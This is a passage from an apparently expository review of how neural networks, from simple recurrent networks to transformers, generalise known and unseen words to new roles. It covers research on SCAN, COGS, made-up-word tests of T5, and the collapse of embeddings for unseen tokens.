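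This is a stronger account of learning than the blackboard offers, but the system was tested on new combinations of known words. It also did not learn to recognise those words. Its sound area contained an assembly for every word before training began, and Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou deliberately left out the learning of speech sounds. They did not test adding a word after training.

A name like "Sonnet" would first need an assembly in the sound area, and the model has no process for making one. Even with that assembly, the name would need a stable assembly among the nouns, which took about ten sentences to form for the original words. It might take fewer in a system that had already learned other words, but the experiments do not show this. Once "Sonnet" had a stable noun assembly, the system should be able to place it correctly in a sentence without relearning the word order, because the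 order is stored in connections between roles and grammatical positions. The model therefore explains how a vocabulary might build up over many sentences, but not how a listener can answer "who is brilliant?" after hearing a name once.

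## Tests that put words in roles they have not held before

Keeping a sentence out of training does not ensure that any word in it has a new role, because the remaining sentences may already include every word in every position. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, found this weakness in two prominent replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He proposed three grades of systematicity, based on how far the test sentences differ from the training sentences:

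| Grade | Training sentences | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Dogs follow men", "Women follow dogs" | "Women follow men" |
| Quasi | "Jane saw Tom", "Mary saw Jane", and other sentences with a clause inside them | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" |
| Strong | "Dogs follow men", "Women follow dogs" | "Men follow women" |

A weakly systematic network handles new combinations of known words. A quasi-systematic network also handles a clause embedded in another, but only if each word in the embedded clause has held the same position in a simple training sentence. A strongly systematic network handles a known word in a position it never held in training, as when "men" becomes a subject. According to *Learn more by training less* (Frank, 2006), by 1994 Hadley also required strongly systematic networks to handle new positions inside embedded clauses. None of these levels covers words absent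 from training.

Hadley argued that people reach the strongest grade early. In his example, a mother at the zoo points and tells her child "this is an otter". The child may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence. He also cited experiments by Katz, Baker and Macnamara as evidence that young children understand newly learned names in sentences within minutes.

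The networks Hadley examined had faced easier tests. Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained a network to work out who did what in short active and passive sentences. Ten nouns, ten verbs and two voices gave 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and gave the right meaning for 97% of the other 250. But each noun appears in each position in 200 sentences. A noun would be missing from a position in training only if all 200 of those sentences were in the test set, which is practically impossible if the researchers chose the test sentences at random, as Hadley thought they had.

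Hadley made a similar calculation for a network by Jeffrey Elman. Its ten nouns and twelve verbs could form at most 1,320 simple sentences, but the first stage of training alone contained 10,000, so many sentences must have appeared several times. He concluded that neither experiment gave evidence of more than weak systematicity.

### Recurrent networks and withheld roles

Elman's simple recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. At each step, the hidden layer receives the new word and a copy of its own previous activations, which serve as a memory of the sentence so far. Training adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next word.

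In 1998 the psychologist Gary Marcus tested whether a simple recurrent network could use a word in a role it had not held in training. The training sentences included "the bee sniffs the rose", "the bee sniffs the lilac" and "a rose is a rose", but never "a lilac is a lilac". The network learned these sentences but could not predict "lilac" after "a lilac is a". *Lack of combinatorial productivity in language processing with simple recurrent networks* (van der Velde, van der Voort van der Kleij and de Kamps, 2004) describes this result and reports a failure on an easier test.

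One study divided eight nouns and eight verbs into four groups. One group contained "boy", "girl", "sees" and "hears", and another contained "dog", "cat", "chases" and "kicks". Every training sentence drew its nouns and verbs from a single group, as in "boy sees girl" and "dog chases cat". The test sentences mixed the groups, as in "dog sees cat". Every word kept a position it had held in training, so this was a test of weak systematicity.

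Van der Velde and colleagues measured how much of the network's output activation fell on words of the wrong grammatical category. The average was 6.1% on the training sentences, but rose to 25% when a sentence mixed two groups and to 30.9% when it mixed four. The networks performed much as they did after a string of seven random words. Van der Velde and colleagues concluded that the networks were predicting mainly from associations between particular words rather than from sentence structure.

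Frank objected that doing worse on new sentences is different from not generalising at all. He compared the networks with an imaginary one that knows the training sentences perfectly but, given a new combination, can use only the latest word. Simple recurrent networks did better than this, but not by enough to count as fully systematic. Frank thought they had too many adjustable weights for such a small language, so they could memorise individual examples. Leaving the recurrent connections untrained improved the results.

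The networks also generalised better when Frank increased the language's vocabulary from 18 words to 42, even though the training set then contained a slightly smaller share of the possible sentences (0.40% rather than 0.44%). A network can learn about each noun separately when a group has only two, but treating the nouns alike becomes more useful when there are five.

Brakel and Frank (2009), in *Strong systematicity in sentence processing by simple recurrent networks*, then tested the harder case. Their language had three nouns for females, three for males and six for animals. In training, female nouns were always subjects and male nouns always objects, while animal nouns could be either. The 10,800 test sentences used male nouns as subjects and female nouns as objects, and included relative clauses, as in "men that like girls chase women".

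Brakel and Frank scored each network by comparing its predictions with the true probabilities of the next word, on a scale where 1 is a near-perfect match. Ten networks averaged 0.906 on the test sentences, and the worst scored 0.856. They compared the networks with a Markov model, which predicts the next word from how often it followed the last few words in training. This model scored only 0.792, even though they gave it an unfair advantage by using the true probabilities to choose how many previous words it considered at each point.

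The networks and the Markov model made different predictions after the first word of each test sentence. In training, male nouns had always been objects, and an object often ends a sentence, so after "men" the Markov model tended to predict the end of the sentence. The networks correctly predicted what could follow a subject. The Markov model did better at a few points, but sometimes for the wrong reason. In "men that like girls chase women", it predicted a verb after "girls" because "girls" had always been a subject, but the subject of "chase" is "men".

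Brakel and Frank attributed the networks' success to the animal nouns, which appeared as objects, like the male nouns, and as subjects, like the female nouns. Training therefore gave animal nouns input weights similar to those of both groups. This brought male and female nouns closer together, although the two had never shared a role. In the best network, the nouns formed one cluster that barely reflected gender.

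This is good evidence that a network without explicit symbols or special wiring can extend a word to a role withheld in training. It also suggests that other words must connect the old role with the new one. Brakel and Frank expected more animal nouns to improve the results but had not tested this. The experiment measured only prediction. A network that predicts a verb after "men" treats "men" as a possible subject, but the experiment did not test whether it could answer a question about who chased whom.

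### "Jump" and "turn left"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, moved the question to the larger recurrent networks that then dominated machine translation. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN, and "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. One network, the encoder, turns the command into a vector, and another, the decoder, produces the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of this design on four main divisions of the commands:

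| What the test commands required | Best average score |
|---|---|
| New combinations, chosen at random | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The random test used 80% of the commands for training, but one of the best designs still scored about 93% on the rest when trained on only 4%. This result matches Hadley's lowest grade, since almost every piece of a test command had appeared in some training command.

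For the "jump" test, training included "jump" only as a command on its own, which made up about a tenth of all presentations. Training also included "walk", "run" and "look", both alone and in every kind of combination. The network then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". In a typical run, the network design that did best across all the experiments got only two of the thousands of test commands right. Both began with "jump and", so the network could start by carrying out "jump" as it had in training.

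"Turn left" also appeared only as a command on its own, but its action, LTURN, appeared in the outputs for other commands. "Walk left" becomes LTURN WALK, for example, so the decoder had a lot of practice placing LTURN among other actions. JUMP occurred in training only as a complete answer. Part of the failure may therefore have been in producing the action rather than in interpreting the word.

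The encoder also failed to group "jump" with the other verbs, so what the network had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice". Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's vectors for different commands using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest command to "run" was "look", with a cosine of 0.73, while the nearest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. In Brakel and Frank's language, by contrast, the animal nouns had made the network's representations of the other nouns more similar.

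The network succeeded with "turn left", but its errors were odd. In a typical run it made 45, all in commands that joined a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left", which a person who understood the longer command would be unlikely to get wrong.

Lake and Baroni accepted that the "jump" test might be too obscure, because a network could lack evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. They therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of these combinations in training, the network got 38.3% of the rest right, rising to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could extend the use of a word, but gradually and with many examples, whereas a rule such as "to do X twice, do X and then do X again" would apply to "jump" at once.

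They found a similar failure in translation from English to French. They added the sentence "I am daxy" to the training data 1,000 times, with the translation "je suis daxiste". The network then correctly translated only one of eight other sentences with "daxy", although all eight patterns, such as "you are not" followed by an adjective, had appeared in training. It got all eight right for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in training. Repeating one sentence with a new word evidently taught the network little about how to use that word in other sentences.

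Researchers disagreed about how much SCAN showed. *Jump to better conclusions (2018)* argues that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation, so a network might pass without the ability the test was meant to measure. *Compositionality decomposed (2019)* describes an experiment by Dessì and Baroni in which convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words in overlapping windows, did better than recurrent ones. The convolutional networks' errors were still scattered in a way that suggested they had not fully learned any of the rules.

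### The hedgehog test

*COGS*, by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, uses a much larger part of English than SCAN and asks for meanings instead of actions. One training sentence is "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the network has to translate it into this formula:

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so the hedgehog is x₁, the eating is x₂ and the cake is x₄. The asterisk marks a noun with "the". The formula identifies the hedgehog as the agent of the eating and the cake as its theme, the thing eaten. In the test, the network has to translate sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", in which the hedgehog is the theme. An answer counts only if it matches the correct formula exactly, so the network has to state who did what, which it does not have to do when predicting the next word.

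The training set has 24,155 examples, and only one of them contains "hedgehog". The test set has 1,000 examples of each of 21 types of generalisation. Eighteen types are lexical: a known word appears in a familiar construction in which it never appeared during training. Some involve verbs. For example, a model may have to interpret a verb in the passive after seeing it only in the active.

Other tests separate a word's grammatical position from its role. "Cobra" appears in training as the subject of "A cobra helped a dog", where it is the agent. In the test sentence "The cobra froze", it is still the subject but now the theme, because freezing happens to it. The network has to infer this role from the verb, since in "The cobra giggled" the word order is the same but the cobra is an agent.

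Three types are structural, meaning that the construction itself is new. In one, a phrase such as "the cake on the plate", which is always an object in training, becomes a subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two test clauses, or phrases such as "in the bottle on the table", nested three to twelve levels deep, while training goes no deeper than two.

Kim and Linzen tested two kinds of recurrent network and a transformer. Transformers, the design behind current language models, let each position in a text draw information directly from other positions. All three networks scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the same kinds as those in the training set. On the generalisation types, the transformer averaged 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%. Scores on each type also varied greatly between copies of the same network that differed only in their starting weights and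 the order of the examples.

Much of the failure was on the structural types, where scores were at or near zero. Deep nesting is hard for people too, but they can follow three to five levels, and the networks failed even there. In about 90% of their errors on nested sentences, the networks ended the formula too early. Scores on the lexical types were higher, and the transformer was close to perfect on turning active verbs into passive ones.

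Giving the transformer five times as many weights did not help, but lexical scores rose substantially when Kim and Linzen supplied 100 training sentences for each test word instead of one. They considered one example a fair challenge because experiments suggest that people can learn a word's meaning from a single use in context.

### Designs that raised the scores

Many researchers responded by building part of the solution into the network. The simplest addition is a copying mechanism, which lets the decoder copy a word from the input into the output. This suits COGS, whose formulas reuse most of the words in the sentence. The decoder can write "hedgehog" in a new place without having learned to produce that word there, but it still has to work out whether the hedgehog is the agent or the theme. Lake and Baroni thought such mechanisms might solve SCAN but doubted they would help much with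 language tasks in general.

Ekin Akyürek and Jacob Andreas used a learned lexicon, a more general form of copying. Their network learns a table that translates individual words, such as "jump" to JUMP. At each step, the decoder can either produce an output in the usual way or point to an input word and use its translation from the table. If the network has learned that "twice" means pointing to the same verb two times, it can do the same with "jump" once the table has an entry for it.

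*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics (2019)* takes a similar approach. One part of the network uses word order to select the next word to translate, and another part translates that word independently of its neighbours. The part that handles order therefore has less opportunity to learn patterns that apply only to "walk" or "run". This design did substantially better on the "jump" test than other recurrent networks.

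Jonathan Gordon and colleagues instead built a symmetry into their network. When "jump" replaces "walk" throughout a command, the correct answer changes only in that JUMP replaces WALK. Their network obeys this rule whatever weights it learns, so it cannot treat one verb differently from another. *COGS* notes that the network solved all the SCAN tests in which a word appears alone in training, but made little progress with longer sequences. The designer has to specify which words are interchangeable, although the "jump" test was largely meant to show whether a network would discover this itself.

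Compositional parsers have the most built-in structure. They first analyse a sentence into a tree of phrases, then compute the meaning of each phrase from the meanings of its parts. A rule for phrases like "the cake on the table" applies wherever a noun phrase can occur, so it treats subjects and objects alike. Unlike copying and word tables, this approach helps with structural as well as lexical generalisation.

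These designs are relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. The symmetric network is systematic because its designers built it to be, and a parser that builds trees is close to a classical system. Like Smolensky's network, these designs do not show that ordinary training would produce systematicity.

Later results with ordinary networks weakened the case for special designs, at least for words in familiar constructions. Róbert Csordás and colleagues considerably raised the scores of standard transformers by changing the training method. They found, among other things, that generalisation can keep improving long after scores on familiar kinds of sentence level off, which is the point at which Kim and Linzen had stopped training.

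Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, trained a transformer from random starting weights for 500,000 steps. It averaged 75% on COGS, against 35% for the transformer of 2020, and scored 87% on the lexical types alone. The later network was also larger and differed in other ways, so longer training may not explain the whole improvement. But it placed most known words in new roles correctly without a copying mechanism, word table or built-in symmetry, so the low scores of 2020 did not reflect a limit of transformers in general.

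### Words that pretraining had already supplied

Pretraining appeared to make the problem easier still. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining improved scores on both SCAN and COGS after models were fine-tuned, or trained further, on each task. Scores improved even when the models had been pretrained only on languages other than English or on computer code, but pretraining on protein sequences mostly made them worse. Google's T5 model, pretrained on a trillion tokens of English, reached about 83% on COGS.

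Kim and colleagues pointed out that T5 had almost certainly trained on sentences with hedgehogs as objects. They compared the problem with Berko's experiments, in which the researcher shows a child a picture of a "wug" and then asks about two of them. If the researcher used "slug" instead, the child could answer "slugs" from memory without knowing a rule for plurals.

They therefore replaced the test words. In one version, a made-up string such as "bahufowu" took the place of "hedgehog" in both the sentences and the formulas, and they confirmed that none of the strings appeared in T5's pretraining text. In another version, each test word became a new token with a new embedding. They also added a control test in which the words kept their trained positions in new sentences, such as "The bahufowu ate the donut" after training on "The bahufowu ate the cake". The scores for T5 were:

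| Form of the test words | Trained position, new sentence | Lexical generalisation | All 21 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English words | 97% | 96% | 83% |
| Made-up strings | 70–78% | 74–80% | 64–69% |
| New tokens, random embeddings | 79% | 37% | 32% |
| New tokens, average of existing embeddings | 38% | 7% | 6% |

The earlier score of 83% therefore overstated how well T5 could handle a word that appeared only in its fine-tuning data. By contrast, in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, replacing the words did not lower the scores of models without pretraining, to which every word was equally new.

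T5's scores fell with made-up strings mostly because it had difficulty handling unfamiliar strings in any role. It did slightly better on strings in new roles than on strings in their trained positions, so the fall is not evidence that it struggled with new roles in particular. Kim and colleagues noted that even these lower scores were competitive with those of some designs built specially for generalisation.

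New tokens with random embeddings gave a different result. T5 scored 79% when the word kept its trained position and 37% on lexical generalisation, so the unfamiliar position made a large difference. The model could produce the new tokens, as about 97% of its answers on the lexical types contained at least one, but many of the formulas were still wrong.

Pretraining had become a disadvantage here. A small version of T5 scored 75% with new tokens when it started from random weights, and 28% after full pretraining. The results in between were irregular, with scores of 52% after pretraining on 50 million tokens and 79% after 100 million. Kim and colleagues concluded that T5 lacked the systematicity of a classical system, which would treat "hedgehog", "bahufowu" and a new token alike once it had learned what each one meant.

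The made-up strings are the closer comparison with a person who hears the name Sonnet, because both consist of familiar pieces. However, T5 trained on the one sentence with "bahufowu" about 400 times, not once, because its fine-tuning made about 400 passes through the training set. The string was therefore already familiar to the model when the test put it in a new role.

### New constructions and the results since 2025

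T5's scores also show that pretraining did little for structural generalisation. Of the 21 types, 18 are lexical, so a model could score 86% overall without getting any structural cases right. T5 scored 83% overall and 96% on the lexical types, which implies an average of only about 5% on the three structural types.

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, questioned whether one of these types is a reasonable test. In the COGS training set, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are always objects. The training set is therefore equally consistent with a rule that any noun phrase can include a description like "on the plate" and a rule that only objects can. They reported that no current model made any progress on the task when trained on that set alone.

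The hedgehog test has a similar ambiguity in principle, since "hedgehog" might be a noun that can only be a subject. But many other nouns in the training set appear as both subjects and objects, which is good evidence that "hedgehog" can too. Jabbar and colleagues found that the task became harder when they disrupted the similarity between the test word and other nouns, as Brakel and Frank's explanation would predict.

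Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, agree that the structural task is harder but deny that it is unfair. Under the strict standard of fairness, proposed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, a test is fair if the training set would give everything needed to a learner that memorises which kinds of part can go into which constructions. Moisio and colleagues think this standard requires the training set to cover too much, and that a good learner should be able to do more than a lookup table can.

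They traced the difference between lexical and structural scores to the COGS data, which has many nouns but very few ways of building a noun phrase. They defined type diversity as the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way, and "a cat on a mat" as another. Training on only two or three kinds of noun phrase puts little pressure on a network to learn that every kind can be a subject, just as there was little pressure on Frank's networks to form a category of nouns when each group contained only two.

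To test this, Moisio and colleagues added adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to COGS, and generated more than a hundred versions of SCAN. Adding new kinds of noun phrase helped transformers with the structural task, even though descriptions after the noun still appeared only in objects. Models generalised better on the more diverse versions of SCAN, and the relationship was as strong for diversity of constructions as for diversity of words. This suggests that the weak structural scores came largely from narrow training data, and that earlier studies were too quick to attribute them to the transformer.

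It also helps to explain why large language models can be so capable even though small transformers fail these tests, since ordinary text contains far more kinds of phrase than COGS does. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar's group found that pretrained models that had already seen descriptions inside subjects had no trouble with the structural task. Such experience is not always enough, however. T5's pretraining text must have included many subjects like "the cake on the table", yet the model averaged only 5% on the structural types, so it failed nearly all the sentences of this kind too.

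Researchers have also adapted the tests for models that learn from examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization (2025)* uses one such version, COGS-QL, which has simpler formulas so that the results depend less on notation. But a high score from a current language model on COGS or COGS-QL would be hard to interpret, because pretraining already included the words and constructions in the test, and may have included COGS itself, which has been public since 2020. The score would show that the model understands the sentences, but not that it can put a word in a role the word has never held. To test that, researchers would need to use made-up words, as Kim and colleagues did, or control everything the model trains on.

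## Why a word absent from training is hard to process

Training never adjusts a network's weights for a word that is absent from the training data. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) described this as a fatal flaw in the networks that most connectionist psychologists used at the time. A person who hears the name Dweezil as the subject of one sentence can use it as the object of another. Marcus argued that these networks could not learn to do the same, however many other names they were trained on.

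### Copying even numbers

Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, illustrates the argument with four examples of a rule for binary numbers: 1010 becomes 1010, 0100 becomes 0100, 1110 becomes 1110 and 0000 becomes 0000. Almost everyone concludes that 1111 becomes 1111. But a network with a separate unit for each digit usually gives 1110 if it was trained only on numbers that end in 0.

Binary numbers that end in 0 are even, so this network has learned to copy even numbers but not odd ones. The original experiment used ten-digit numbers and a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. The network learned to copy all 1,024 possible numbers when it trained on all of them. After training on the even numbers alone, it turned a string of ten 1s into nine 1s followed by a 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the speed of learning or the order of the examples made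 no difference.

The failure follows from the rule that changes the weights. For each example, the change in a weight is

learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activation of the sending unit

With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error signal of 0.5, the weight from a unit with an activation of 1 changes by 0.05, while the weight from a unit with an activation of 0 does not change. The last input unit has an activation of 0 for every even number, so its weights keep their random starting values. The last output unit is trained, but its target is always 0, so it learns to output 0. Its weights depend on its own errors, not those of the other output units, so it does not learn to copy its input even though the other nine do.

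The network's answer is reasonable in one sense, because the rule "copy everything except the last digit, and write 0 there" fits every training example. Marcus objected only that people infer a different rule from the same examples.

The same thing happens with words if each word has its own unit. His simple recurrent network, which could not complete "a lilac is a", also failed with the made-up word in "a blicket is a". It sometimes predicted a familiar word such as "rose" and sometimes predicted no word strongly. He also reported that such a network could not answer questions about new people after training on exchanges like "John loves Mary. Who loves Mary? John does." This is very close to Feldman's question about Sonnet. More names would not help, because training on 999 names does not change the weights for the thousandth.

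The network could still make sensible predictions after a new word. After training on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan, it was given "John blickets", whose verb was absent from that training, and activated "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70 each. But further training on "John blickets Susan" lowered its activation of "Mary". A person who hears "John blickets Susan" does not become less willing to accept "John blickets Mary".

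Jeffrey Elman replied with a case in which his network did generalise. Marcus answered that, unlike copying, this case did not require a new output for each new input. The distinction also helps explain why Brakel and Frank's networks later succeeded. They were given "men" in a new role but had to predict only familiar words, whereas a network repeating "blicket" must produce the new word itself.

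### Spreading a word over many units

If each word is a pattern over many units, a new word can be a new pattern over units that are already trained. Marcus raised two objections to this reply. The first is that some features of a new word may still be untrained. Suppose "rose" activates one unit for roses and another for flowers, and "lilac" activates a unit for lilacs and the same flower unit. A network trained only on "a rose is a rose" would continue "a lilac is a" with the flower unit but not the lilac unit.

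Overlapping patterns are also ambiguous when several words are correct. Suppose a network represents Arthur with units 1 and 2, Victoria with 3 and 4, Penny with 1 and 3, and Mike with 2 and 4. To name Penny's children, Arthur and Victoria, it switches on all four units, which is also the pattern for Penny and Mike together.

In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) agreed that networks fail when single units stand for particular items or properties. But in most modern networks, single units have no such meaning. Each word is a vector in which almost every number is non-zero, so training on other words changes the weights that a new word will use.

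A network with one hidden layer was trained to classify pairs of ten-number vectors as the same or different, then tested only on vectors that had not appeared in training. It did better than chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after more than 1,000 examples. It learned faster if the vectors had first been trained on a few unrelated yes-or-no properties.

A network can do this for any two vectors by subtracting one from the other. For (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the absolute differences are 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2. For two copies of (0.6, 0.8), the total is 0. Every pair uses the same weights, all of which are 1, −1 or 0. Geiger and colleagues used this solution to show that suitable weights exist, and the experiment showed that training can find weights that work about as well.

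However, "same" and "different" are familiar outputs. A language model normally produces a word by scoring every item on a fixed list, and it doesn't learn to choose items that were never correct answers in training. To get around this, Geiger and colleagues had a recurrent network produce a vector, then selected the item with the nearest vector. The network could then complete patterns like "ga ti ga" with new items. But, as with the clean-up list in Plate's vector scheme, those items had to be added to the list from outside the network before it could produce them.

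### Same or different, for symbols never seen

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) studied these difficulties mathematically using what they called template tasks. A template is a string with blanks, or wildcards, and each example fills every wildcard with a different symbol. The right answer depends only on the template. For example, the answer to "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?" is 5 whether Alice is giving Bob oranges or Rob is giving Ada apples.

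In the simplest task, the answer is +1 ("same") for the template αα and −1 ("different") for the template αβ. A network might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, then be tested on CC and CD.

Training a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, provably fails to make it handle new symbols, whatever the amount of training data, even though weights that solve the task exist. The proof assumes a separate input unit for each symbol in each position. The units for "C in second place" and "D in second place" stay inactive throughout training, so only their random starting weights distinguish them. The network's average output over all possible starting weights must therefore be the same for CC and CD. The correct answers are +1 and −1, so this shared average is wrong by at least 1 for one of them.

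This supports the argument about silent units, but applies to fewer networks than it may seem to. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) objects that networks usually look up an embedding for each symbol first. With embeddings, C has the same random vector in both positions, so the proof no longer works. In one experiment, a fully connected network with embeddings was trained on half of a set of symbols and then judged pairs made from the other half. It did substantially better than chance when the set had more than about 500 symbols, and was almost perfect with more than about 4,000. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports that the result also depends on how much training changes a network's internal features. Networks whose features change a lot learn the relation itself, while those whose features barely change remain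 sensitive to irrelevant details of the items.

Transformers have an advantage here because of attention, the operation that passes information between positions. It compares the vectors at two positions, and a comparison can reveal that two symbols match even if neither appeared in training. For any set of templates that do not overlap, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a transformer's error on new symbols is, with high probability, at most

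C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a small chosen probability that the bound fails, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The bound also has a further chance of failing, which shrinks rapidly as n grows. The first term falls in proportion to 1/√n and allows for random errors in the training labels.

The second term depends on ρ, which measures the diversity of the symbols. It equals 1 divided by the highest probability that any symbol has of filling a wildcard in an example of any one template. With 1,000 equally likely symbols, each has a 2 in 1,000 chance of appearing in an example of αβ, so ρ is 500 and √(1/ρ) is about 0.045. With 4,000 symbols, ρ is 2,000 and √(1/ρ) halves. But if one symbol appears in half of the examples of a template, ρ cannot exceed 2, however many other symbols there are. Repeating the same few names in more sentences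 would therefore not be enough for the guarantee.

The theorem covers a simplified transformer with one layer of unlimited width, in which training changes only the final weights. It shows that enough varied data will work, but not how much is needed, because it leaves C unspecified. In experiments with ordinary small transformers, generalisation improved with more data, as the theorem predicts, but even very simple tasks took many examples.

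The first of their two repairs makes it easier to detect when two symbols match. An attention head, one of several units that carry out attention in parallel, scores a pair of vectors x and y as xMyᵀ, where M is a matrix adjusted during training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced M with M + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is a single trainable number. This adds a times the dot product of x and y to the score. If symbols are represented by random vectors of length 1, the dot product is 1 when the symbols are the same and close to 0 when they differ, whether or not they appeared in training. On several template tasks, adding this one number per head cut the data needed about tenfold.

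### Copying a new symbol

Transformers did much worse when they had to produce the new symbol. In the simplest such task, the network has to copy its input, so after training on A, B and C, it has to answer D with D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that transformers failed at this as their embedding dimension increased, so larger models did worse than smaller ones.

This happens because a head multiplies each vector by a second trained matrix, V, before passing it on. Training on symbol A changes V mainly in the direction of A's vector, which helps with a new symbol D only if D's vector points partly the same way. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them is typically about 0.1 if they have 100 numbers and 0.01 if they have 10,000. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, when the embeddings are very long, progress on the trained symbols at the start of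 training brings almost no improvement on a new one.

Their second repair replaces V with V + bI, where b is another trainable number. The head now also passes on b times the original vector. Training on A, B and C can increase b, and the same b applies to D. Since the model uses the same vectors to read symbols and to score them as outputs, passing on D's vector gives D a high score.

Marcus might have called this an implementation of a symbolic copy instruction, as he did a network with one input unit joined to one output unit by a weight of 1, which copies any number it receives. But such a copying route may also arise without being designed. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that, through ordinary training on text, some attention heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had developed matrices with strong diagonals, which resemble the added multiples of I. Adding both repairs to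 GPT-2 increased its 117 million parameters by only 288. When they trained the model from scratch on a small collection of Wikipedia text, the repairs lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 64.00 to 60.46. On a larger collection, they lowered it only from 16.83 to 16.40.

### New words that become indistinguishable

A copying route works only if the new symbols have different vectors. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that training makes the output vectors, or unembeddings, of unseen tokens almost identical. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its unembedding with the network's final vector, then converts the scores into probabilities.

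At each step, training moves the unembedding of the correct token towards that final vector and the unembeddings of all other tokens away from it. A token that never occurs is never correct, so its unembedding always moves away. The size of each update depends on the probability the model gave the token. Once the model has learned that unseen tokens do not occur, their probabilities are all close to zero, so they receive nearly the same tiny updates. Weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also shrinks the differences between their vectors.

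Lazić and colleagues proved that, after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the distance between the unembeddings of two unseen tokens is at most

(1 − λη + ηr²p) × the previous distance

In this expression, λ is the strength of weight decay, η is the learning rate, r is the greatest possible length of the final vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. The distance must shrink whenever r²p is less than λ. Suppose λ is 0.1, η is 0.01 and r²p is 0.02. The factor is then 1 − 0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.9992. One step may shrink the distance by only 0.08%, but after 10,000 steps at most about 0.03% of the original distance remains.

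The proof does not cover AdamW, the training method commonly used for transformers. But in experiments with AdamW, unseen tokens also became much more similar to one another than tokens in the training data did. This happened even without weight decay if the network normalised its final vector, as most transformers do.

Many models use one vector for both the embedding and the unembedding of a token, so the collapse affects the model's input as well as its output. The network then receives almost the same vector for two new names. In the successful experiments with "same" and "different", by contrast, the new symbols had random vectors that remained far apart. A similar problem may help explain why T5 did much worse on COGS when new tokens' embeddings started as the average of existing ones than when they started as random vectors.

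### Logic problems with unseen symbols

Lazić and colleagues tested the effect on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The model had to write out its reasoning before answering, which meant repeating the symbols. Each problem contained 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules. The transformers had ten layers and 60 to 75 million parameters, and trained on problems whose symbols came from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600. Another 100 tokens never appeared in training.

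Standard transformers solved problems with familiar symbols but failed when even the symbol in the question was new. They left the new symbol out of their reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one, and often answered "no" when the right answer was "yes".

Lazić and colleagues then added copy attention, a separate set of heads that sends the original embeddings straight to the output stage. This is a more flexible version of the repair that adds bI. With copy attention, models trained on 600 or more symbols learned early to handle a single new symbol, but only the model trained on 9,600 kept this ability as training continued. None could solve problems in which every symbol was new, because the vectors for unseen symbols had collapsed.

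To prevent the collapse, they either froze the embeddings at their random starting values or repeatedly replaced them with new random ones. The second method is called active forgetting. Suraj Anand and colleagues had already found that it helped models with unseen tokens, but had not identified the collapse as a reason. If the embeddings change every 100 steps, the model can't rely on what it has learned about a particular symbol's vector, and has to learn a procedure that works with new ones. The table gives the results on unseen symbols:

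| Treatment of embeddings | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Failed | Handled one new symbol after training on 9,600, but failed when all were new |
| Frozen | Succeeded | Succeeded with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps | Succeeded after training on enough different symbols | Succeeded |
| Reset every 100 steps, for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Failed after the resets stopped | Succeeded except after training on only 150 symbols |

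The last row shows that collapse does not always prevent success. The unseen vectors became similar again (cosine about 0.9) after the resets stopped, but the model with copy attention had apparently learned to focus on tokens sharply enough to tell them apart.

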